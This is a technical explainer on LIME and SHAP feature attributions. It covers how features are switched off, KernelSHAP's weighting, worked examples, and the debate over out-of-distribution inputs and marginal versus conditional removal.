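# Switching features off: the assumption behind LIME and SHAP explanations

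## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by switching features off

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a product review, a photograph or a row of a table, and returns a number, which is the prediction. For a product review, that number might be a probability of 0.9 that the review is positive. Many models are too large for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction from their inner workings, so LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. They switch parts of the input off, record how the output changes, and give each part a score for its effect. Researchers use the term ablation for removing part of an input to see what changes.

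Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* with an example that shows why people want such scores. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which its accuracy did not reveal.

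SHAP followed a year later, when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected LIME to an older idea from game theory. Both methods are still in use. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys LIME variants for text, images and tables. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) calls KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, "widely used", and *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) applies it to the columns of relational databases.

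Most models accept only complete inputs. A credit model that takes income as an input needs some number there, so somebody has to invent an "off" state for income. LIME and SHAP assume that every part of the input has such a state, that the state is neutral, and that the model's output with some parts switched off reveals something about its output for the whole input.

### Components, masks and removal rules

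A component is a part of the input that the explainer switches on or off, such as a word, an image segment or a table column. A mask vector holds a one for each component that is on and a zero for each that is off. For the text "a dull film", the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps "a" and "film" and switches off "dull".

The model cannot take a mask as input, so the explainer needs a removal rule to turn the mask into an input the model can process. If the rule is to delete the word, the mask above becomes "a film". A different rule would produce a different text from the same mask. A component's attribution is its final score, which is positive if its presence raised the output and negative if its presence lowered it.

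Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, $d$ the number of components and $z$ a mask. Let $h_x(z)$ be the input that the removal rule produces from $x$ and $z$. Then $f(h_x(z))$ is the model's output when only the components marked with a one in $z$ are on. If $z$ is all ones, $h_x(z)$ is $x$ itself.

### LIME step by step

LIME is a local surrogate explainer. It explains one prediction by fitting a simple model, the surrogate, to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

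LIME begins by splitting the input into components. In a text these are the distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) worked through the default code in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* and point out that if "good" occurs ten times, all ten copies disappear together. In an image the components are super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and a zero in the mask turns the patch grey. Tables work differently, because LIME first cuts each numerical column into ranges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives an example in which the user learns that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8" matters. Switching that component off means moving the value into some other range. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, describe how the code draws a fresh random value from the new range each time.

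LIME then generates random masks. For text, it picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to $d$ equally likely, and then picks which words to remove at random. It does this 5,000 times by default. The altered copies often differ a lot from the original. In a text with fifteen distinct words, more than half of the copies lose eight words or more, and one in fifteen loses all of them. For images, *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a uniform draw from all possible masks, which greys out half the segments on average.

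LIME then converts each mask into an input and queries the model, which takes most of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 queries to a forest of a thousand decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and that explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

The copies do not all count equally. Each one receives a weight for its closeness to the original,

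$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance between the masks, which depends only on the share of words that are off: if $s$ of $d$ words are off, $D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$. The default width makes $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. A text that has lost a fifth of its words then has a weight of about 0.91, a text that has lost half of them still has 0.50, and the empty text has 0.0003. "Local" is a rather generous word for a neighbourhood in which half a text counts for half as much as the original.

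The last step is the fit. LIME looks for a constant $\beta_0$ and one coefficient $\beta_i$ per component that together reproduce the model's outputs on the $n$ copies as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_x(z_k)\Big(f(h_x(z_k)) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta).$$

The bracket is the surrogate's error on one copy. Weighted least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its weight. The coefficients $\beta_i$ are the attributions.

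The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, in the original paper by limiting it to at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. Solving this exactly takes too much computation, so LIME first picks $K$ components with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those $K$ by least squares. The default code for text uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients mildly. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty has little effect.

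This procedure works as expected on simple models, where its scores can be checked against a known answer. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. When the model is linear, each word's attribution is close to the word's coefficient in the model times its weight in the document. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that columns the model never uses receive zero, apart from sampling noise.

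The choice of width $\sigma$ can change an explanation, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to make it. In one of their documents, the attribution of the word "came" was negative for a narrow width and positive for a wider one, with the model and the text unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that no linear surrogate will fit a model that is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. They also noted that some behaviour doesn't correspond to any component that can be switched off. For example, greying out one patch after another cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image.

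### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

SHAP starts from a problem about sharing. Several players earn a joint payoff, and each should receive a fair part of it. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule, now called the Shapley value. To use it on a model, treat the components as players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the components in the set $S$ are on. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

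$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The square bracket is the change in output when component $i$ is added to the components in $S$. If all components start off and are switched on one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are on just before $i$ is switched on. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that $i$ makes over all orders.

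The argument for using this average, the Shapley value, is a proof that no other way of assigning scores meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output with everything on and the output with everything off. Components with identical effects must get identical scores, and a component that never changes the output must get zero. When two games are added together, each component's score must be the sum of its scores in the separate games.

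However, the proof takes $v$ as given and does not specify what $v(S)$ should be for a model that has never received a partial input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this "often the most consequential modelling choice". Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features that stay on, which is conditional removal. By default, KernelSHAP uses marginal removal, an easier method that replaces the switched-off features with values from the data without regard to the features that stay on.

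Computing the formula directly takes $2^d$ values of $v$, over a million for twenty components. Lundberg and Lee found a way round. They showed that LIME's own regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the penalty $\Omega$ and replaces the closeness weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of ones in the mask. The method that uses these weights is KernelSHAP. In practice it fits the regression to a sample of masks, so its output is an estimate.

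The denominator is zero and the weight infinite for two masks, the one with every feature on and the one with every feature off, so the software treats them as constraints. The surrogate's constant must equal the model's output for the empty input, and the constant plus all the attributions must equal the output for the complete input. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows the usual method, which is to solve for all attributions except the last and set the last to the remainder of the required total.

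LIME gives a reduced input less weight as more components are switched off, and its default weights for text give the empty input almost none. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to inputs with nearly all components on or nearly all off. With fifteen components, a mask with one component on has the same weight as a mask with one off, and about 1,700 times the weight of a mask with seven on. KernelSHAP must also match the model's output on the empty input exactly. As a result, SHAP's attributions depend heavily on how the model behaves when few or no components are on.

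### The "missingness" axiom and missing data

Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value from three properties of their own. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model's output on the complete input. Consistency requires that a component's attribution not fall when its effect on the model grows or stays the same. They called the third property missingness, a name that is easy to misunderstand.

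The missingness axiom requires that a component with a zero in the mask of the input being explained receive an attribution of zero. That mask normally consists of ones, so the axiom rarely has any effect. Sarpong and Commey restate it for explainers that replace a switched-off component with a fixed baseline value. In their version, a component that already has its baseline value must receive an attribution of zero. If the baseline is black, an image segment that is already black can get no credit, whatever it depicts, because switching it off changes nothing.

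In the ordinary sense, data is missing when a value is unknown, as when a patient's record has no blood pressure because nobody measured it. The missingness axiom does not cover how a model handles such a gap, or whether an input with a component switched off resembles one with a real gap. A method can satisfy the axiom and still give the model inputs that it handles badly.

### Three choices behind every removal method

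*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, in a single framework. In this framework, three choices define each method: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's effect.

LIME and KernelSHAP explain the same model behaviour, the prediction for a single input. Other methods in the group explain the model's error on one example or its accuracy over a whole dataset. As a summary, LIME reports the coefficients of an additive model, and KernelSHAP reports Shapley values. To remove features, LIME replaces them with default values in images and random values in tables, while KernelSHAP uses values drawn from the data. The choices of behaviour, summary and removal are independent, so anyone can combine one method's removal rule with another's summary. Covert and colleagues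 built and compared more than sixty new explainers this way.

They also say a removal rule should ensure that a feature's original value has no influence on the output once the feature is off. By this standard, LIME for tables does not fully remove a feature, because it always draws the replacement from a range other than the original one. The original value therefore still determines which values the model can receive.

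LIME and SHAP are more alike than their derivations suggest. Without its penalty, LIME's regression can produce several known measures if only the weights on the masks are changed. KernelSHAP's weights give Shapley values. Equal weights give Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory, which averages a component's effect equally over all sets of the other components. If only the complete input and the inputs that lack one component count, each attribution is the drop in output when that component alone is switched off. Much of the choice between LIME and KernelSHAP is therefore about how much each reduced input should count. No set of weights can make up for a removal rule that produces inputs on which the model's output means little.

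### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose an imaginary sentiment model returns the probability that a text is positive, the text is "not good", and the removal rule deletes words. The two words are the components, so there are four masks, few enough to query the model on all of them.

| "not" | "good" | Input to the model | Output | LIME's closeness weight | KernelSHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
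| 1 | 1 | "not good" | 0.1 | 1 | infinite (exact match) |
| 0 | 1 | "good" | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | "not" | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | empty text | 0.5 | 0.0003 | infinite (exact match) |

Each word can come first or second, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.4 - 0.5) + (0.1 - 0.9)\big] = -0.45$$

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9 - 0.5) + (0.1 - 0.4)\big] = +0.05$$

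The two scores add up to −0.40, the change in output from the empty text (0.5) to "not good" (0.1). The small positive score for "good" is the average of two opposite effects. The word raises the output by 0.4 on its own but lowers it by 0.3 when added to "not".

A linear fit with equal weights on the four masks gives the same attributions, −0.45 and +0.05. Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal when there are only two components, but they generally differ when there are three or more. The fit is poor, and is off by 0.175 on each of the four outputs. In the model, "not" reverses the effect of "good", which a sum of two separate effects cannot express.

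If the model instead returned 0.9 for the empty text and its other three outputs stayed the same, the Shapley values would become −0.65 for "not" and −0.15 for "good". The score for "good" would change from slightly positive to negative, even though the model behaves exactly as before on every text that contains a word. "Good" gets a positive score if the output for the empty text is below 0.6 and a negative score if it is above 0.6. Nobody writes an empty review, and an ordinary sentiment model may never have been trained on one, so there is little reason to think that its output for the empty text is a meaningful baseline.

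LIME's closeness weights give the empty text almost no influence on the attributions. If each of the four masks enters the fit once with the weight in the table, the attributions are about −0.80 for "not" and −0.30 for "good", whether the empty text scores 0.5 or 0.9. Each attribution is about the score of the full text minus its score with that one word deleted. But the attribution for "good" then depends almost entirely on the difference between the scores for "not good" and "not", and the single word "not" is also unlike a real review.

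## What must be true for an "off" switch to mean something

The model's output for the single word "not" helped to set both attributions in the "not good" example, although nobody writes such a review. Whether an output like that belongs in an explanation depends on conditions that LIME and SHAP take for granted. Researchers mostly discuss these conditions together, as the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. The assumption is easier to test if it is split into four premises:

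1. Separability: each component can be off while the others stay on, and every combination makes sense.
2. Neutrality: the off state carries no information of its own.
3. Familiarity: the model treats a reduced input as it treats ordinary inputs.
4. Relevance: the difference in output with and without a component is what the user wants to know.

### Premises about the reduced input

Separability holds for a model that predicts the price of a new car from a list of optional extras. Buyers can order a sunroof, a tow bar or heated seats in any combination, so every mask describes a car that somebody could buy.

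In many ordinary tables, switching off one column can produce an impossible row. A table often stores the month as twelve columns, with a one in the column for that month and zeros in the rest. Only twelve of the 4,096 possible patterns of ones and zeros represent a month. Suppose KernelSHAP explains a sale made in June and takes its replacement values from a row for March. If it switches off only the June column, the sale has no month. If it switches off only the March column, the sale has two. Treating the twelve columns as one component solves this, but grouping is harder to apply to looser links, such as the one between a person's age and years of employment. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report the complaint that marginal removal, which ignores such links, leads to "impossible data points".

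Neutrality depends on the model as well as on the replacement value. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. They trained image networks on photographs with a random 90% of the pixels replaced by the average colour. Because the choice of pixels was random, the replaced pixels gave no clue to the subject of the photograph, and the networks could learn from the training data to treat them as uninformative.

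Removing parts of an input is not neutral when the pattern of missing parts reveals the answer. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined two-stage text classifiers, in which the first stage selects some words and the second classifies the text from those words alone. They trained another model to predict the classifier's decision from the mask alone, without the words. On film reviews, where a random guess is right half the time, this model was right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another. LIME's masks cannot reveal the answer this way because they are drawn at random, but the masks in an ablation test can because they come from an explanation.

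Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second leak that random masks do not prevent. A classifier may choose one class by default whenever it detects no sign of the others. For example, a model that reports "healthy" unless it detects signs of disease will treat a scan with its contents removed as evidence of health.

### Premises about the model and the user

A linear model satisfies familiarity automatically. If it adds a fixed amount to the price of a house for each square metre, it adds the same amount whether or not a house with those features could exist. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of an image network that correctly found a brain tumour on a scan. Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changed the network's answer to "healthy", even though the tumour was still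 visible. A radiologist would ignore the black patches. An off state can therefore contain nothing relevant and still change the model's answer, so neutrality and familiarity need separate checks.

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions that comes from the method of removal and not from the lost information. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues remove components at random from many inputs and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of reduced inputs, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

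$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they move apart.

However, even an ideal model can score above zero. Suppose 60% of the scans in a collection show a tumour. With every patch removed, the best guess is always "tumour", so an ideal model's share of "tumour" predictions would rise from 60% to 100%, and its score would be $\ln(1/0.6)$, or about 0.51. The measure therefore counts some correct responses to lost information as bias. The single brain scan is better evidence that familiarity failed, because the blackened patches hid nothing relevant.

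The comparison between "on" and "off" must be relevant to the question being asked. Covert and colleagues connect feature removal with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs in one but not the other, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. This is the right comparison for a developer who suspects that a newsgroup classifier depends on the word "Posting". The developer can delete the word and see whether the classification changes.

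Relevance can fail even when the other three premises hold. Imagine two spam filters. One blocks any message that contains "lottery" or "prize", and the other blocks a message only if it contains both. Someone whose message contains both words wants to know whether deleting "prize" would get it through. With the first filter it would not, and with the second it would. Yet if 1 stands for "blocked" and 0 for "let through", the Shapley value of "prize" is the same for both filters:

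$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-0)+(1-0)\big] = 0.5.$$

Both scores are correct Shapley values, but they don't help this sender. For a message of just these two words, LIME's default weights would give "prize" a score of about 0 with the first filter and about 1 with the second. Those scores are closer to what the sender needs.

The choice of components can also change which question an explanation answers. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, discuss a food product with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. If the component is "has this amount of sugar", it is off both for a product with no sugar and for one that is pure sugar. A user who asks whether less sugar would change the prediction therefore gets an answer that combines the effects of less sugar and more sugar.

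### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Mill's method requires two cases that differ in only one respect. When an explainer replaces part of an input, the model loses information and also receives input that may be unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues argue that if the model then performs worse, nobody can tell which change is responsible.

Hooker and colleagues draw their main evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard image network classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. They then trained the same type of network from scratch on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was evidently enough to classify most photographs, so the loss of information accounts for at most about 13 of the 76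 percentage points that the original network lost.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Finding Feature Importance*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the output. The claim that the model would have kept its prediction if the input had been familiar describes a different model with different training. The network that reached 63.53% was indeed a different network. The original could not classify photographs with so few pixels left, and that is a fact about the network being explained.

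An experiment by Hooker and colleagues supports this objection better than it supports their own argument. They generated data with sixteen columns, only four of which contained the signal. They removed columns in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that had no signal, and the accuracy of a linear model still fell quickly. They took this as a sign that removal without retraining gives misleading results. But their formula also adds a shared random disturbance, about ten times as strong as the signal, to all sixteen columns. A linear model fitted to these data relies on the twelve columns to cancel the disturbance in the other four, so its accuracy falls when they are removed. A model trained on the four columns alone can cancel the disturbance within those four, so retraining makes the fall disappear. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original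 model relied on the twelve columns, while retraining measured how much information the remaining columns held.

Still, replacing features both removes the old values and inserts new ones, and it is reasonable to ask which of these mattered. Researchers can investigate this without a second model by trying several replacement values on the same one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does this for the internal parts of neural networks. It distinguishes deletion, the loss of a part's information, from "spoofing", the insertion of information that conflicts with the rest. To keep spoofing small, the method replaces the part with whichever constant harms the model's performance least. The remaining harm is a better estimate of how much the lost information contributed to performance. So Hooker and colleagues go too far if they mean that the two causes can never be separated, and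 Hase and colleagues have not shown that the distinction is meaningless.

### The social misalignment argument

Hase and colleagues agree that explanations should not depend on unfamiliar inputs. They count at least fifteen papers that raise concerns about such inputs, mostly because models predict poorly on them. They consider this too weak a reason when the aim is to explain the model as it is, including its poor predictions. Their own argument starts from the people who read explanations.

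Hase and colleagues call an explanation socially misaligned when people expect one kind of information from it and get another. They take the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg, who point out that people read intentions into an explanation. A reader shown a few highlighted words may assume that the model reached its decision by weighing those words. If the highlight was produced another way, it misleads the reader, even if it is accurate in some technical sense.

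Their first premise is that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to use a feature as evidence, not chance or design choices unrelated to the evidence. The second premise is that a model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on such chance and design choices, through the random seed and the model's prior. The seed is the number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The prior is the set of outputs the model tends towards because of its design and starting point, before it is trained on the task. Since LIME and SHAP calculate attributions from outputs on reduced inputs, the seed and the prior affect the attributions too. People who take the scores as a record of what the model learned are then mistaken.

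Hase and colleagues illustrate this by imagining BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, so that "good" is positive and "gross" is negative. To measure how much a word matters, they replace it with the MASK token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. BERT's earlier language training used this symbol to mark gaps to fill, but the sentiment training never includes it. The classifier still outputs a probability for MASK, even though no sentiment example labeled it positive or negative.

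Much can depend on that probability. Suppose the classifier gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "gross" 0.05. With only one component, the Shapley value is the output for the word minus the output for MASK.

| Output for MASK | Attribution of "good" | Attribution of "gross" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.05 | −0.85 |
| 0.2 | +0.75 | −0.15 |

If one seed produced the first row and another seed produced the second, a user would conclude that the first classifier hardly responds to "good" and the second hardly responds to "gross", even though the two classifiers could give the same output for every word in the dictionary. The comparison between the words still holds, because their attributions differ by 0.90 in both rows.

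The result would mean more if the classifier had learned about MASK from data, because its output for MASK would then reflect the real uncertainty about a hidden word. In a dictionary where 60% of the words are positive, that output should be about 0.6. The attribution of "good" would then be +0.35, which is how far the word moves the prediction from the best guess without it. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend training models on reduced inputs, though they do not guarantee that this removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

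*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a test of how much importance scores depend on the seed, using models of student performance in four courses. Changing only the seed used to train the model led to large variations in the scores, while changing the explainer's seed had a much smaller effect. This fits the second premise but doesn't establish it, because the test used counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to an input that would alter the prediction, rather than LIME or SHAP scores. Models trained with different seeds can also learn to use different evidence on ordinary inputs, in which case different scores would be correct.

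The first premise is harder to defend as a general claim about people. It fits a doctor who wants to know which signs of disease led to a diagnosis, but it fits less well for an engineer looking for faults, who may be glad to learn that a seed has changed something.

### Behaviour on odd inputs is still behaviour

A critic can reply that the output for MASK came from the model like any other output, so an explanation of the model may as well include it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) support this reply with a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into a program. A 20-year-old cannot have 30 years of employment, but anyone can enter those two numbers and the program will return a result. Within the program, the inputs cause the output, however the features are related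 outside it. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore fix them and use marginal removal for the others, even when this produces odd combinations.

Janzing and colleagues tested their proposal on linear functions, for which they could calculate the correct attributions. Marginal removal came closer to those attributions than conditional removal did. But a linear function behaves the same way on odd inputs as on ordinary ones, so their experiments don't show what happens with a network that fails when part of a scan turns black.

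The reply succeeds when the question is about the program itself. An engineer may need to know what an image network does when dirt covers part of the camera lens, and a security tester may want to find strange inputs that produce a dangerous output. The reply also succeeds when someone asks whether a program uses a certain column at all, because with exact marginal removal, any nonzero score shows that it does.

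Chen and colleagues add the case of a rejected loan applicant, who has to deal with the bank's actual model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending platform, and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set the features to their averages one by one, in rank order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal-removal ranking than with the conditional-removal ranking. But the marginal ranking was bound to do well, because for this kind of model the Shapley value under marginal removal equals the change in the log odds of default from setting a feature to its average. With a more complex model, an applicant might get advice based on combinations of features no applicant could have.

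The reply misses the point when the user wants to learn about the world. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment, for example, cares little about which ones a particular model used. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional removal spreads the credit across the group, and ranking genes this way recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal removal.

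Auditors who look for discrimination do want to know about the program, as the reply supposes, but specifically about how it treats real applicants. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that attributions based on inputs outside the data distribution are sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour there. Sridhar and colleagues note that a dishonest developer can exploit this weakness to hide a model's use of race or gender. Such a model could discriminate against real applicants but show no bias on the altered copies that an explainer generates, so the auditor would record genuine outputs of the model and still miss the discrimination.

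## What value stands in for a missing feature

The number that an explainer puts in a switched-off column can determine which columns get credit for the prediction. Some tables have real gaps, and a gap can be evidence, as when a test result is missing because a doctor saw no reason to order the test. But most models of tabular data need a number in every column, and researchers mostly choose the replacement number by one of three rules.

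### Three rules for filling in a column

Let $x_S$ be the case's values for the features in $S$, which stay on, and let $\bar S$ be the features that are off. Baseline removal takes every replacement from one fixed reference case $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Replacing missing features with values from a reference case shows how each feature contributed to the difference between that case's output and the output being explained. A bank could use an applicant who only just qualified for a loan as the reference case.

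Marginal removal averages the output over replacements from the whole dataset. With $X$ for a randomly chosen row,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

This is the program's average output when someone sets the inputs in $S$ and lets the others vary as they do in the population. If age is on and equals 20, the replacement values for years of employment still come from people of all ages.

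Conditional removal averages only over cases that share the values in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

This is the expected output given only the values in $S$. For a 20-year-old, the replacement values for years of employment come from other 20-year-olds.

Choosing a baseline is harder than computing one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against using zero in every column, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Nobody has a height of zero, and a column for gender may use zero for either sex. If the baseline is the average person instead, someone of average height gets no credit for height, and it no longer matters which sex is coded as zero. But the average of a column of zeros and ones is a fraction that no row contains. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, concludes that none of the usual baselines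 is more broadly applicable than the others and looks for ones that carry no information about the answer. Other researchers have an algorithm learn the baseline.

Marginal removal uses many reference cases, so no single one has to be chosen. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes it as averaging the baseline attributions over reference cases drawn from the data.

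### Two columns that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional removal on a small example. A table has two columns, and half its rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second column. The case to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

| Removal rule | Both off | Only $x_1$ on | Only $x_2$ on | Both on | Attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
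|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only when $x_2$ is on and $x_1$ is off. Marginal removal then draws $x_1$ from the data, where it is 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Under conditional removal, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1 too, so the expected output is 1. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is then

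$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25.$$

The baseline (1, 1) is identical to the case, so there is no difference to explain. All four rows of attributions are correct Shapley values for the same model and case.

Now replace the model with

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(1 - x_2).$$

The extra term is zero on both kinds of row in the table, so $g$ and $f$ agree on every real case. They differ only on (1, 0), where $f$ returns 1 and $g$ returns 11, and that input never occurs.

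| Removal rule | Attributions for $f$ | Attributions for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (6, −5) |
| Baseline (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only $x_1$ is on, marginal removal feeds $g$ the impossible row (1, 0) half the time, and the average output is $(11 + 1)/2 = 6$. The attributions follow from that number:

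$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 6)\big] = -2.5.$$

On real cases $g$ returns only 0 or 1, so a score of −2.5 describes an effect that could not occur in any real case. Still, $g$ responds to its second input and $f$ does not. Marginal removal reveals this difference, while conditional removal hides it.

Even the term "marginal" covers two procedures. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that KernelSHAP draws values for all the switched-off features together, which keeps the links among them. An older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each value separately. The two procedures give the same result for $f$. For $g$, separate draws can produce the row (1, 0) even when both features are off, and the attributions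 change from (3, −2.5) to (1.75, −3.75).

### Is dropping a feature an intervention?

Janzing and colleagues hold that marginal removal is right because dropping a feature is an intervention on the program's inputs. They rely on a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl between seeing a value and setting it. Someone who sees that $x_1$ is 1 in a real row learns that $x_2$ is 1 as well. Someone who types a 1 into the program's first input learns nothing about the second. Pearl writes "do" for setting a value, and for a program with output $Y$,

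$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the formula for marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee treated it as an easy approximation to conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal formula correct, and they warn researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional quantity.

Their main example is the score of 0.25 for $x_2$, a column that $f$ never uses. The Shapley value guarantees a score of zero to components that have no effect on $v$, not on $f$. Under conditional removal, switching on $x_2$ raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1, so $x_2$ counts as a contributor and its score does not break the guarantee, though it may seem to.

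Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten columns. Conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that an auditor who saw such a score for a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and they extended KernelSHAP to dependent features. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye and colleagues also favour removal that respects dependence. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, credit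 Frye and colleagues with drawing attention to the problem of leaving this region. They think baseline and marginal removal put too much weight on the algebra of a model and too little on the statistics of the data. In the model $g$, for example, the term that produces the score of −2.5 is part of the algebra but has no effect on any real row.

Experiments have not settled the matter, because each side measured success by its own definition. Aas and colleagues reported more accurate approximations to the "true" Shapley values, which they defined as the conditional ones. In their tests on linear models, Janzing and colleagues took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution of feature $j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. This is exactly the feature's Shapley value under marginal removal, so the tests were almost bound to favor that method.

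### What each rule costs

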